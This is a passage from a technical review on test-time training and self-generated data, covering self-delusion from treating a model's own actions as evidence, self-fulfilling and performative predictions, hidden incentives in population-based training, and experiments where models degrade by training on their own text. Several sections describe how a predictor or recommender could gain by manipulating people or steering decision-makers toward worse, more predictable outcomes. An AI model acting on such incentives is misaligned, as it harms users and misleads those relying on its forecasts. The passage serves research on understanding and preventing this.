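The zero average assumes a fixed context and a tiny, unclipped step. In a real stream, each token becomes part of the context for the next one, so a small change in the weights can lead the model to write text it otherwise would not have written.

Real systems also clip their updates, shrinking any step that is too large. Suppose clipping limits the change in either logit to 0.5η. Writing the first token still raises its logit by 0.2η, but writing the second now lowers it by only 0.5η instead of 0.8η. The first token's logit then rises by 0.06η on average, which favours the token that was already more likely. TTT-E2E clips a step based on a whole chunk, so the effect there could be quite different, but the average change need not be zero.

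Something similar happens in reinforcement learning. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) analyse training with random rewards, which contain nothing to learn. Without clipping, these rewards don't change entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's predictions are, on average. The usual clipping rule introduces a bias by limiting how far a token's probability may change. The limit on increases lowers entropy, while the limit on decreases raises it. This is a different kind of clipping, so the result doesn't show which way a clipped self-update would be biased.

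For these reasons, Luo and colleagues don't conclude from the calculation that sampling at temperature one is safe. Their model still got worse when it sampled from the full distribution.

### When a model takes its own action as evidence

What people write depends on what they know, so a model trained on their text learns to infer that knowledge from their words. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, where a model answering a question about a research paper guesses at random that the author is Maxwell. In the training text, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so once "Maxwell" is in its context, the model may predict further text as if Maxwell were the author and repeat the mistake.

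The error comes from confusing conditioning, which means using an observed value as evidence, with intervention, written do(a), which means setting the value from outside. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a farmer's sprinkler that runs for longer in some seasons than in others. The farmer can learn something about the season from how long the sprinkler has been running, but not if the farmer set that time by hand.

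*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) applies this distinction to models that both predict and act. In its smallest example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records don't include what the expert knew.

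The model works perfectly as a predictor. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly assigns probability 1 to the prize being there. When the model has to choose a box itself, it picks each with probability one half, since the expert opened each equally often. If it picks box 1 and treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, it again assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, although the real chance is still one half.

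Let θ be the hidden fact (here, where the prize is), a the action, and o the observation that follows. The two ways of updating are

p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) p(a | θ) p(o | θ, a)

p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) p(o | θ, a)

The two formulas differ only in the factor p(a | θ), the probability that the expert would take this action if θ were true. The action is good evidence about θ when the expert chooses it, but not when the model does. If box 1 turns out to contain the frog, the formula with do(a) gives probability 1 that the prize is in box 2. The formula without it gives no answer, because it has ruled out both boxes.

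Ortega and colleagues also simulate a choice among five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its play as an intervention, the probability that machine 3 is best falls from 20% to about 8%. If it treats the play as evidence of what the expert would do, the probability rises to 33%, because the expert's preference for the best machine outweighs the loss. In that case, each further loss on machine 3 doubles the odds that it is the best machine, relative to each of the others.

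In one run without the correction, the model never tried the best machine, played the same wrong one in 19 of 20 rounds, and won five times in all. The model settled mostly on a wrong machine in two of the three runs without the correction, but ended up mostly playing the best one in all three runs with it.

This is consistent with an average update of zero. In the box example, the model becomes certain of box 1 in half of all runs and of box 2 in the other half, so its average belief stays at one half. The harm is that in each run, the model becomes confident for no reason.

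The delusion arises only if a hidden fact influences both the action and what follows. If the model can see where the prize is, both formulas give the same answer. They also agree if the expert's choice didn't depend on θ, since p(a | θ) is then the same for every θ. Sometimes the observations reveal so much about θ that the extra factor p(a | θ) hardly matters. And if the action itself determines θ, as when a programming agent sets a value in a file, the action is good evidence about θ.

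### What this means for test-time training

Attention alone can produce this delusion, but test-time training can also store the mistake in the weights, where it persists after the passage has left the attention window. If a model trains on a passage in which it guessed "Maxwell", it becomes more likely to write "Maxwell" in similar contexts. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model retrained on a large amount of its own text will only confirm its biases.

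For an agent, the training text contains both its own commands and the world's replies, and the loss is the sum of two parts:

−log p(a) − log p(o | a)

In the box example, the model's loss on its own choice is 0.69 nats wherever the prize is, so that loss contains no information about the boxes. Suppose that after choosing, the model is 99% sure it will find the prize. Its loss on the reply is 0.01 nats if it finds the prize and 4.6 nats if it finds the frog, so only the reply can correct the model when it wrongly expects the prize.

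This suggests leaving the model's own tokens in the context but excluding them from the loss, much as do(a) removes the factor p(a | θ). The match is only partial, because the attention layers still process those tokens as ordinary text, which may lead to the same false conclusion.

A model's own text can still help by restating information the model already has, even when it adds little new evidence. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents that saw the true result of each possible action with agents that imagined the results. Over 1,590 decisions, true results raised the three models' accuracy by 8.1 to 11.0 percentage points, while imagined results changed it by −1.2 to 0.1 points. Over full games, however, imagining results raised one model's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%. Notes that only restated what the agent had already seen produced about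 two thirds of this gain.

### Fine-tuning on the model's own interactions

Ortega and colleagues propose a fix that requires an expert during training. After the model acts, the expert, who knows the hidden fact, shows what the right action would have been. The model learns to predict the expert's action, never its own.

Douglas and colleagues show that a model can also recover without an expert, by training on the results of its own actions. They trained a small transformer on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the switches had the same correct setting in every game. The other five varied, and only the experts knew them. Since the experts always succeeded, the model learned to expect the lock to open after its own guesses too. The researchers then had it play, labelled the games in which it didn't find the code as failures, and trained it on them. Their measure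 of delusion, which compares the predicted chance of success with the real one, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model still didn't know the last five settings, and its accuracy at finding the code barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

The failure labels are essential because they come from the game. In another of their examples, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, and any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time. A model trained on random players and asked to play like a winner starts with a diamond only a third of the time, since most random players who start that way choose a heart later and lose. If the model then retrains repeatedly on its own winning games, the share rises to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, and tends to 1. The model generates all the moves itself, but keeping only the wins adds information about which moves work. The update rule for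 test-time training does not filter the model's outputs by whether they succeed.

These are small games, and Douglas and colleagues leave tests on full-scale language models to later work. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models on slot-machine problems like the one above, using either expert examples or rewards. The trained models did better overall than untrained ones, but were more likely to stop exploring too early and fail badly.

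Ordinary chat training makes models respond differently to their own text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat models' predictions were less spread out when they read their own answers than when they read other models' answers to the same questions. The model they tested before chat training showed no such gap. But greater confidence after reading their own answers doesn't show that models discount those answers as evidence. The study also didn't test agents whose context alternates between their own commands and the environment's responses, where a model would most need to tell the two apart.

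## Theory and toy tests: whether the loss rewards making the world easier to predict

A model whose behaviour affects its data can lower its loss by predicting the data better or by making the data easier to predict. In the earlier forecasting example, retraining led to the stable forecast of 2 even though 2.4 had a lower loss. It matters for safety whether any realistic training method leads a model to make its data easier to predict, because people and text can become more predictable in ways nobody wants.

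### The worry about prediction, and the stop-gradient reply

AI safety researchers debated this question in 2019. One argument for concern starts from the fact that a model often has to predict where a passage is heading to predict the next word well. Suppose an assistant names a historical battle worth studying, and its operators then train it on articles about that battle. If the model picks its answer by predicting each battle together with the articles that would follow, it may favour a battle whose articles are clear and repetitive, and therefore easy to predict. It would be choosing an answer partly for its effect on later data, even though it was trained only to predict text.

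If naming a battle guarantees articles about it, it would be a mistake to count the difficulty of predicting those articles as evidence against the name. A model that predicts one token at a time does not need to consider the later articles, but a system that judges whole passages by rough rules might still make this mistake. When the right answer comes from outside text, training tends to correct the mistake, because it makes that answer harder to predict. That correction is missing if the model trains on an answer it wrote itself.

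The main reply to the worry is that a gradient step doesn't account for how a model's choice of token affects its later losses. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin a poem or a multiplication table. Either way it will write 100 more tokens, with an average loss of 3 nats each in the poem and 0.1 in the table, so beginning the table would lower the total loss by 290 nats. But the update on the first token depends only on which token the model wrote and how probable that token was, not on this difference. If the model samples at temperature one, the two possible updates cancel on average.

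By contrast, a method that scored whole runs and changed the logits to reduce the expected total loss would raise the table's logit by an average of η × 0.5 × 0.5 × 290, or 72.5η.

In ordinary pretraining, the model can't make the next word easier to predict, because the word exists before the model guesses it. In test-time training, the model may have caused the text to exist, but the text is still fixed by the time the system computes the loss. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, traces effects only through the program's operations, so the gradient doesn't account for how a reader reacted to an answer or how an agent changed a website.

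### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about an all-purpose prediction machine whose builders argue over whether it will learn to manipulate the world. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that by default the machine would not look for self-fulfilling predictions. Maxwell compares it with a stock analyst who is about to call a company overvalued, realises that the column will make investors sell, and so looks for a column that will still be true after people have read it. That search is an extra step beyond what a simple predictor does, which is to turn its inputs into a prediction. The prediction it is about to make isn't among those inputs.

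In the comments, Lukas Finnveden objected that this depends on how the machine trains. On a fixed dataset, its predictions can't change the answers. But if the machine predicts real events and gets its loss afterwards, trial-and-error training would favour versions that find self-fulfilling predictions. Maxwell thought this sounded more like reinforcement learning than the design in the post. Finnveden conceded that gradient descent is harder to analyse, because it computes the gradient as if the data stayed constant.

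Evan Hubinger raised a different objection. If the machine's data contain enough information about the machine itself, it has to model its own predictions. Training favours simple models, and the simplest one may use the same machinery to make predictions and to represent them. The machine would then treat itself as a special part of the world after all. Maxwell didn't accept this, and the exchange ended without agreement.

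A predictor can be unsafe even if it is myopic, meaning that it minimizes only its loss on the current question. Such a predictor has no incentive to accept a worse score now in return for easier data later. But as *IID vs Myopia* points out, it can still choose strategically among self-fulfilling prophecies. If a prediction can affect the outcome it is scored against, a manipulative choice can lower its loss immediately.

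### Self-fulfilling predictions can win without any credit

The stop-gradient reply concerns whether training rewards a prediction for its effects. In a comment on John_Maxwell's post, Vanessa Kosoy showed that self-fulfilling predictions can take over even without such a reward.

In Kosoy's model, a predictor outputs A or B on each round, choosing A with probability p, its current estimate of how often A occurs. If it outputs A, then A happens 99% of the time. If it outputs B, then B always happens. The learning rule updates p to match how often A occurs, ignoring any effect of the outputs. Since A occurs with probability 0.99p, slightly less than the estimate, p falls towards zero and the predictor eventually outputs only B.

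The speed depends heavily on the learning rule. Suppose the estimate starts at one half. If the rule gives every past round equal weight, the average estimate over many runs takes more than 10^30 rounds to halve. If the rule moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, the average halves in about 700 rounds. Test-time training usually has a constant learning rate, so it is more like the faster rule.

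B wins only because announcing it makes it come true slightly more reliably than the alternative. Because B is certain once announced, this looks like selection for a more predictable world. But if both announcements always came true, neither would gain on average, even if B led to much easier data in later rounds.

Demski describes a similar process involving a person who tends to do whatever the machine predicts. The first predictions make the person's behaviour slightly more regular. The machine learns these regularities, especially those that work best as suggestions, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. Demski thinks the machine and the person together perform an optimisation that the learning algorithm alone does not. A user who accepts most of an assistant's suggestions could have the same effect on an assistant that trains on their conversations.

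### What a forecaster who counts its influence would announce

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies an expert who accounts for the influence that the stop-gradient leaves out. The expert knows how each possible forecast would affect the outcome and picks the forecast with the highest expected score.

A scoring rule scores a forecast once the outcome is known. It is strictly proper if only an honest forecast gets the highest expected score, provided the forecast can't affect the outcome. The logarithmic score, the log of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, is strictly proper, and its negative is the loss that language models train on.

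Let p be the probability the expert announces for some event, and f(p) the event's real probability after the announcement. The forecast is honest if p = f(p), which makes it a fixed point. Under the logarithmic score, the expected score is

S(p) = f(p) log p + (1 − f(p)) log(1 − p)

and its slope as p changes is

(f(p) − p) / (p(1 − p)) + f′(p) log(p / (1 − p))

The first term is the slope when the outcome's probability stays fixed, and it is zero exactly when the forecast is honest. The second term comes from the forecast's effect on the outcome. At an honest forecast, only the second term remains, and it is zero only if p is one half or the forecast has no influence at that point. If raising the forecast also raises the real probability, the second term pushes the expert towards more extreme forecasts.

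Suppose that announcing a forecast p makes the event's real probability f(p) = 0.35 + 0.5p. The honest forecast is 70%, with an expected loss of 0.61 nats. The expert minimizes expected loss by announcing about 90%, which lowers it to 0.54 nats. The real probability then rises to about 80%, so the forecast is about ten percentage points too high.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this example generalizes. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the only honest forecast doesn't get the best score, even when the world damps the forecast's influence. If the function f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is honest with probability zero, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

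They also bound the error, which can grow with the strength of the influence. They then simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes, using a quadratic scoring rule. The best-scoring forecast differed from the real probabilities by an average of 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors.

When there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, a different scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Such a rule must weight accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might be more accurate near two thirds than near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A language model chooses among thousands of tokens, so changing its scoring rule wouldn't be enough if its training took its influence on the outcome into account.

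### An honest forecast can still be a bad one

Ordinary gradient training uses only the first term of the slope. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this training leads to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. They suggest that a model trained this way could be safer because it doesn't select among fixed points to serve any goal. But this also means that nothing steers it towards a good fixed point.

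In one example, a newspaper's model forecasts the chance of a run on a bank, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the real chance of a run once readers had reacted to them. If training moves the forecast towards the real chance in small steps, a model that starts at 55% ends at 10%, and one that starts at 65% ends at 90%. Both final forecasts have an expected loss of 0.33 nats, so minimising the loss does not favour the outcome in which the bank probably survives.

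*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a case with no honest forecast. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one group of patients, the real chance is 90% without this care and 20% with it. Gradient training never settles, as with the earlier forecaster that jumped between 0 and 1. An expert who accounts for the forecast's influence would get the best available score by announcing exactly 70%, the closest forecast to 90% that doesn't trigger the extra care. Most of these patients would then die.

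### Joint scoring rules as a remedy

One way to avoid the problem is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible decision. The hospital could ask for the chance of death with extra care and the chance without it, then decide whether to give the extra care. If forecasts affect outcomes only through the decision, the forecast for a given decision has no further influence on the outcome.

However, the expert can now influence the decision. Hudson takes an example from Othman and Sandholm, who proved that no symmetric scoring rule for a single expert solves this problem. (A symmetric rule treats all actions and outcomes alike, so nobody has to specify which outcomes are desirable.) A decision-maker wants an event that has a 50% chance under action 1 and a 25% chance under action 2. If the expert reports both chances honestly, the decision-maker picks action 1, and the expert's expected loss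 is 0.69 nats. If the expert claims a 20% chance for action 1 and is honest about action 2, the decision-maker picks action 2, and the expert's expected loss falls to 0.56 nats. The expert gains by steering the decision-maker to the worse action because its result is easier to predict.

Hudson's solution is to use at least two experts and reward each with its own score minus the average score of the others. These rewards always add up to zero. An outcome that is easier to predict raises every expert's score equally, so no expert gains by bringing it about. The decision-maker takes the most favourable forecast for each action and picks the action whose forecast is best.

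Suppose one expert claims 20% for action 1 and the other honestly reports 50%. The decision-maker picks action 1. The false forecast has an expected loss of 0.92 nats and the honest one 0.69, so the honest expert gains 0.22 and the other loses the same amount. If both experts lie, each scores zero, but either could gain by switching to the truth. Hudson proves that the decision-maker picks the best action in every equilibrium, that is, whenever no expert can do better by changing only its own forecasts. The paper also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum rules of this kind work, which suggests that this incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

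The proof assumes that every expert knows the true probabilities and that the list of actions is detailed enough to cover the choices the forecasts could influence. For example, if a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecasts may still influence what the diner orders there. In the basic version, experts have a strict incentive to be honest only about the action the decision-maker takes.

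Hudson tested joint scoring on small neural networks in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. To create the problem, he ran the gradient through the forecasts' effect on the decision during training. Without joint scoring, the model became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose, but its accuracy across all actions rose and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With joint scoring, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving.

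Joint scoring would probably add little to ordinary test-time training. When Hudson scored a model against an identical copy of itself, the model behaved like one trained without the gradient through the decision, a gradient that test-time training already leaves out. It also doesn't address Kosoy's problem, in which training reinforces a prediction simply because it came true.

### When an incentive is present but hidden

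The stop-gradient argument applies to a single learning rule. Real systems often have several layers of training and selection, and a layer that doesn't treat the data as fixed could reward the model for changing it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Such a shift can be good, as when a collision alarm changes its data by preventing crashes.

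The researchers call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the behaviour is too hard to learn, so the researchers built two very simple "unit tests" in which a learner should pursue any revealed incentive.

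The supervised test asks a learner to forecast two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best forecast for the current round is zero for both. But if the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for one number, the other has no variance in the next round. Suppose both numbers start with a variance of 1. Forecasting zero for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per round. Forecasting just over 0.5 for the first number each round adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the second number's error in later rounds, so the total in those rounds is about 1.25. A learner fails the test if it uses this effect to reduce its later error.

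The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action, with these rewards:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the agent's immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers its reward in the next round by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its immediate reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect. Cooperation would show that it had learned to act on the incentive to influence its future situation.

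Ordinary learners almost always passed. They used gradient descent in the supervised test and REINFORCE in the dilemma. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that follows, and here it counted only the current round's reward.

Then they added an outer loop of population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly varies the copies' settings, such as the learning rate. The loss and rewards stayed the same, but learners now often failed both tests. Failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner that does well by influencing its data. They were also more common with shorter intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to copy such a learner.

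### Two ways the incentive gets through

One explanation is that the outer loop evaluates results over a longer period than the inner learner does. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over an interval. Agents then learned to cooperate only when the interval was longer than one round.

Under population-based training, agents cooperated even with intervals of one round, so there must be a second explanation. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, which raises its current score. Suppose five cooperating agents all score 0, and after each round the outer loop uses only that round's scores to replace the worst agent with a copy of the best. If one agent starts defecting, it scores 0.5 and the outer loop copies it. Two rounds later, both defectors are playing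 against their own earlier defections and score −0.5. The outer loop then starts replacing them with copies of cooperators, so cooperation wins.

The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that mostly repeats itself gets a biased sample. If its previous action matches its current one 90% of the time, defecting averages −0.4 and cooperating −0.1, so cooperating gets the higher estimate even when only immediate rewards count.

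Three of the five Q-learning runs in Krueger and colleagues' main results failed, with the agent cooperating in about 80% to 90% of rounds. In a larger set of 30 runs that includes those five, ten failed. The failures occurred only when the agent started with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and its previous action counted as cooperation. Without this setup, the agents always learned to defect. The experiment shows that the correlation can be enough by itself to cause failure, but not that ordinary Q-learning often has this problem.

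### Context swapping and a simulated recommender

The researchers also proposed a remedy called context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. A learner that makes its environment easier then leaves the benefit to the next learner, so the outer loop is less likely to favour it. In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was a population of ten agents with intervals of one round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With context swapping, none of the Q-learning agents ended up mostly cooperating.

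A simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article gave less encouraging results. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. A small neural network trains to predict the click. Seeing an article always increases that type of user's interest in similar ones. The more the top article interests users, the more likely they become to return. The recommender can therefore improve its accuracy by learning what people like, by changing what they like, or by changing who visits.

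Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using the same random seeds. With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more in total. This could be because better recommenders have more influence, so the researchers compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Recommenders with population-based training caused more change than ordinary ones above 60% accuracy, but less below it.

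The ordinary recommenders also changed their users, because the researchers built that influence into the simulation. Usually only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. Hiding the incentive removes a reason to change the users but doesn't prevent the change.

Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the changes under population-based training, and it hindered learning in the ordinary recommenders. The copies of the environment start with the same users but diverge as the recommenders influence those users, so after a swap a learner may face an audience that needs different recommendations. In the unit tests, the right behaviour was the same in every copy.

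### What an outer stage could add to test-time training

Test-time training can also have an outer stage, such as the one that prepares TTT-E2E's starting weights. This stage creates no incentive to influence the data, because its text is fixed in advance and no choice of starting weights can change it to make it easier to predict. So although the stage differentiates through the later updates, it doesn't bring back the credit that a single gradient step leaves out.

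Suppose developers instead let the model write or act during this stage, trained the fast weights on the resulting text, and chose the starting weights with the lowest average loss on that text. Starting weights that led an agent to shuffle soap back and forth could then score better than ones that led it to finish the task, because the simulator's replies would be easier to predict. The outer stage would favour starting weights that produce chunks that are easy to predict, even if each update during use treated its chunk as fixed.

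Whether the outer stage rewards making later data easier to predict would depend largely on how it computes its updates. If it differentiated only through the model's predictions and treated the sampled words and the environment's replies as fixed, it would still leave out the effect of those words and replies on later data. Using REINFORCE on the total loss, or comparing many copies and keeping the best, would include that effect. This is an inference from experiments by Krueger and colleagues, which used small learners and simple environments, not language models that train during use.

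A live outer stage doesn't have to use prediction loss. Lu and Kankanhalli train their policy on improvements in the answer's score, so predictable text earns no reward unless the score also improves. This kind of objective doesn't directly reward making the data more predictable, though it can have other faults, such as rewarding answers that score higher without being better.

Developers could also create an outer stage without intending to. A company might run several versions of an adapting assistant with different learning rates, measure how well each predicts its own users' messages, and keep the best. This resembles population-based training, and could favour a version whose users have become more predictable. Context swapping would be a poor fix, because moving a model to a different user after every step defeats the purpose of adapting to each user. Scoring every version on the same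 outside text, which none of them could have influenced, would be simpler.

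## Experiments in which a model trains on its own text or its own votes

The theory does not determine what happens when a language model trains on a long stream of its own text, so researchers have to test it. In a study by Luo and colleagues, each model wrote and trained on 105 chunks of text, together about the length of a novel, and the harm was large. Other researchers have studied a shorter loop, in which a model answers each question many times and training rewards the most common answer. This has often made models far more accurate, although some runs collapse.

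### Damage over long streams

Each run in the text-stream study consists of 128 chunks of 1,024 tokens. The first eight come from a book in PG-19, a collection of old books. The model then writes 105 chunks. The other 15 are passages from later in the same book, which the researchers use at intervals to measure the model's loss. After each measurement they restore the weights and the attention window, so the test passages can't affect what the model writes next.

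Each run that keeps the updates from training on the model's own text has a control run that discards them. Both runs start from the same weights and opening text, and both keep the updates from training on that opening. The damage is how much more the loss on human-written text rises in the first run than in the control.

The researchers used TTT-E2E models of three sizes, with the same six books and five random seeds for each. They left out two other books that the larger models seemed to have already learned. On one of these, the largest model's loss was about a tenth of the smallest model's.

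Keeping the self-written updates raised the loss by 3.01 nats at 125 million parameters, 6.00 at 760 million and 0.40 at 3 billion, and all three 95% intervals exclude zero. The smallest model ended with a loss of 6.39 nats, compared with 3.38 for its twin, which did not keep the updates. It therefore gave the correct token a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 1 in 600, compared with about 1 in 30 for the twin.

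The damage built up slowly, and the twins stayed close together over the first eight self-written chunks. Tandon and colleagues stopped their test at that length, which would explain why they found no harm.

The largest model was damaged least, but the middle model was damaged twice as much as the smallest, and the models' training also differed, so these results don't show that larger models are safer. The damage also depends heavily on the choice of books. In the paper's other experiments with standard updates, the damage to the smallest model ranged from about 1.2 to 3.2 nats, and on four longer books the 760-million-parameter model lost only 1.26 nats. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size.

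### The same updates help on human-written text

Weight updates during use aren't harmful in themselves. When the smallest model processed eleven streams of human-written text, keeping the updates lowered its loss by 0.034 nats. In a separate comparison on eight books, learning from human-written text resulted in a loss 0.35 nats lower than discarding the updates from self-written text did.

Luo and colleagues found the same failure outside TTT-E2E, in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model whose developers hadn't prepared it for updates during use. They trained four of its existing weight matrices using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001. Training on its own text raised the model's loss by 1.231 nats, while training on human-written text lowered it by 0.168 nats.

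At a tenth of that learning rate, the self-written updates did no clear harm (0.026 nats, with an interval from −0.071 to 0.122), and the benefit on human-written text was still 0.139 nats. A similar change worked less well for TTT-E2E. When the researchers shrank its updates to one sixteenth of their normal size, the damage fell from 1.19 to 0.39 nats, but the benefit also fell, from 0.092 to 0.041 nats. Smaller steps may also only delay the damage beyond the end of a 128-chunk run.

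### A frozen model writes the text

Unlike a book, text in the closed loop is written by a model and influenced by the learner's earlier updates. To separate the effects of these two differences, Luo and colleagues had a frozen copy of the starting model write all the chunks while a second copy trained on them. A model still wrote the text, but it came from outside the learner, whose updates could not affect it.

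The damage fell by 98.3% in the smallest model, from 3.01 to 0.05 nats, and by 98.8% in the middle one, from 6.00 to 0.07 nats. The learner still trained on machine-written text after every chunk, so neither the text's origin nor the number of updates can explain the failure.

The distance the weights moved doesn't explain it either. In a matched comparison, the closed-loop model's weights ended 0.9% away from their starting values, compared with 1.4% with the frozen writer and 1.8% with human-written text, which improved the model.

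The earlier two-token example suggests why a frozen writer helps. In the closed loop at temperature 0.5, the target kept rising as the learner approached it. With a frozen writer, the target would stay at 94.1% and the learner could settle there. A frozen writer also limits random drift, because training on its text moves the learner's predictions back toward the writer's whenever they diverge.

### Reading bad text and learning from it

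By the end of the closed-loop runs, the models were writing almost nothing but repetitions. A measure of repeated four-token sequences, which runs from 0 to 1, reached 0.99, compared with 0.02 in runs that discarded the updates. Such text could worsen predictions just by filling the attention window, even if the weights never changed.

The researchers therefore saved some of the degraded text and gave it to models that had adapted to different books. Each model first read the text without updating its weights. The researchers then restored the model's starting state and had it read the same tokens with updates. Reading alone raised the smallest model's loss on human-written text by 1.606 nats. Reading with updates raised it by 3.874 nats, so the weight changes added 2.268.

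The harm from reading bad text should fade once the text leaves the attention window, but the harm from updating on it remains in the weights. The updates also harmed the 3-billion-parameter model. Updating on recorded text added 0.19 nats, and the average increase was above zero for each of the six books used for the recordings and each of the six books used for testing.

We can't subtract these figures from the 3.01 nats of the main experiment to find the share due to feedback, because the models received different text. The replay shows that text from a failed loop can damage a model that didn't write it. This matters if one system's output can reach another's training stream.

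### Keeping or discarding a single update

To find out what one update does, Luo and colleagues paused runs just before an update and made two copies of the model. Both copies read the same self-written chunk, but only one kept the update from it. Both then predicted a new passage of human-written text. The table gives the increase in loss (in nats) from keeping the update, for the smallest model.

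| Self-written chunk | After keeping earlier updates | After discarding earlier updates | After training on a frozen writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 33 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 65 | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 97 | 0.113 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

A single update on text the model wrote itself does very little harm to a healthy model, but the same kind of update does about eighteen times as much harm late in a closed-loop run as at the start. By then both the weights and the text have deteriorated, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

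On average, the updates also lowered the loss on the chunks they came from, by 0.035 nats in the closed loop and about 0.14 nats in the other two conditions, so the training loss can't serve as a warning sign.

### Gradient conflict

The harm from an update depends on whether it moves the weights in a direction that also suits other text. Let g_self be the gradient of the loss on the self-written chunk and g_real the gradient on the next human-written passage. For a small step with learning rate η, the loss on the human-written passage changes by approximately

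−η (g_self · g_real)

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive, and an update that improves the fit to the self-written chunk also lowers the loss on the human-written passage. If they point in opposing directions, the update raises that loss.

The researchers measured the angle between the gradients for 96 updates in each of four settings, which combined two model sizes with two histories. Updates with more strongly opposed gradients did more harm, with rank correlations between −0.50 and −0.79. The gradients were almost unrelated on average (a cosine of about −0.005) when the models had discarded their earlier self-written updates, but the average cosine was about −0.1 after a closed-loop run.

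In the damaged models, the gradients from two human-written passages had an average cosine of 0.48, so different passages from books changed the weights in largely similar directions. Self-written text pushed the weights slightly the other way. Measuring this conflict requires a passage of human-written text, so the model's own output isn't enough to detect it.

### Most of the late damage comes from a few runs

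The average harm from updating on late passages hides large differences between runs. Luo and colleagues took eight-chunk passages from seven points in each of 24 recorded closed-loop runs and gave every passage to three fresh models, with and without updates. At the first point, updates made the models worse by 0.044 nats on average and never by more than 0.5. By the last point, the average had risen to 0.75 nats, but the median had fallen to 0.006. Updates did more than 0.5 nats of harm in only 12 of the 72 comparisons at that point, all from the same four runs.

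The number of damage measurements above 0.5 nats grew from zero to three, six, nine and finally twelve. Each of the four runs affected all three fresh models, so this pattern suggests the runs became harmful one at a time. Once a recording had done more than 0.5 nats of damage to a model, its later passages always did too.

A typical late passage was therefore harmless to a fresh model, even though almost all the closed-loop text was repetitive by the end. Repetition alone is a poor guide to which text is harmful. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, even the model that discarded its updates scored 0.83 on the repetition measure, and its loss on human-written text didn't rise.

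### How much the sampling method matters

The standard runs used temperature 1 and top-p sampling at 95%. For the smallest model, the researchers also tried several alternatives. Typical sampling keeps tokens whose probability is close to the average under the model's predicted distribution, and a repetition penalty makes tokens less likely if they have already appeared in the current chunk. The last column gives the average rise in loss per interval over the final four measurement intervals.

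| Sampling | Damage (nats) | Late rise per interval |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, top-p 95% | 3.01 | 0.134 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 99% | 3.35 | 0.150 |
| Temperature 1, all tokens kept | 1.45 | 0.198 |
| Temperature 0.7, top-p 95% | 2.22 | 0.170 |
| Typical sampling, 95% | 2.93 | 0.095 |
| Repetition penalty of 1.1 | 0.88 | 0.003 |

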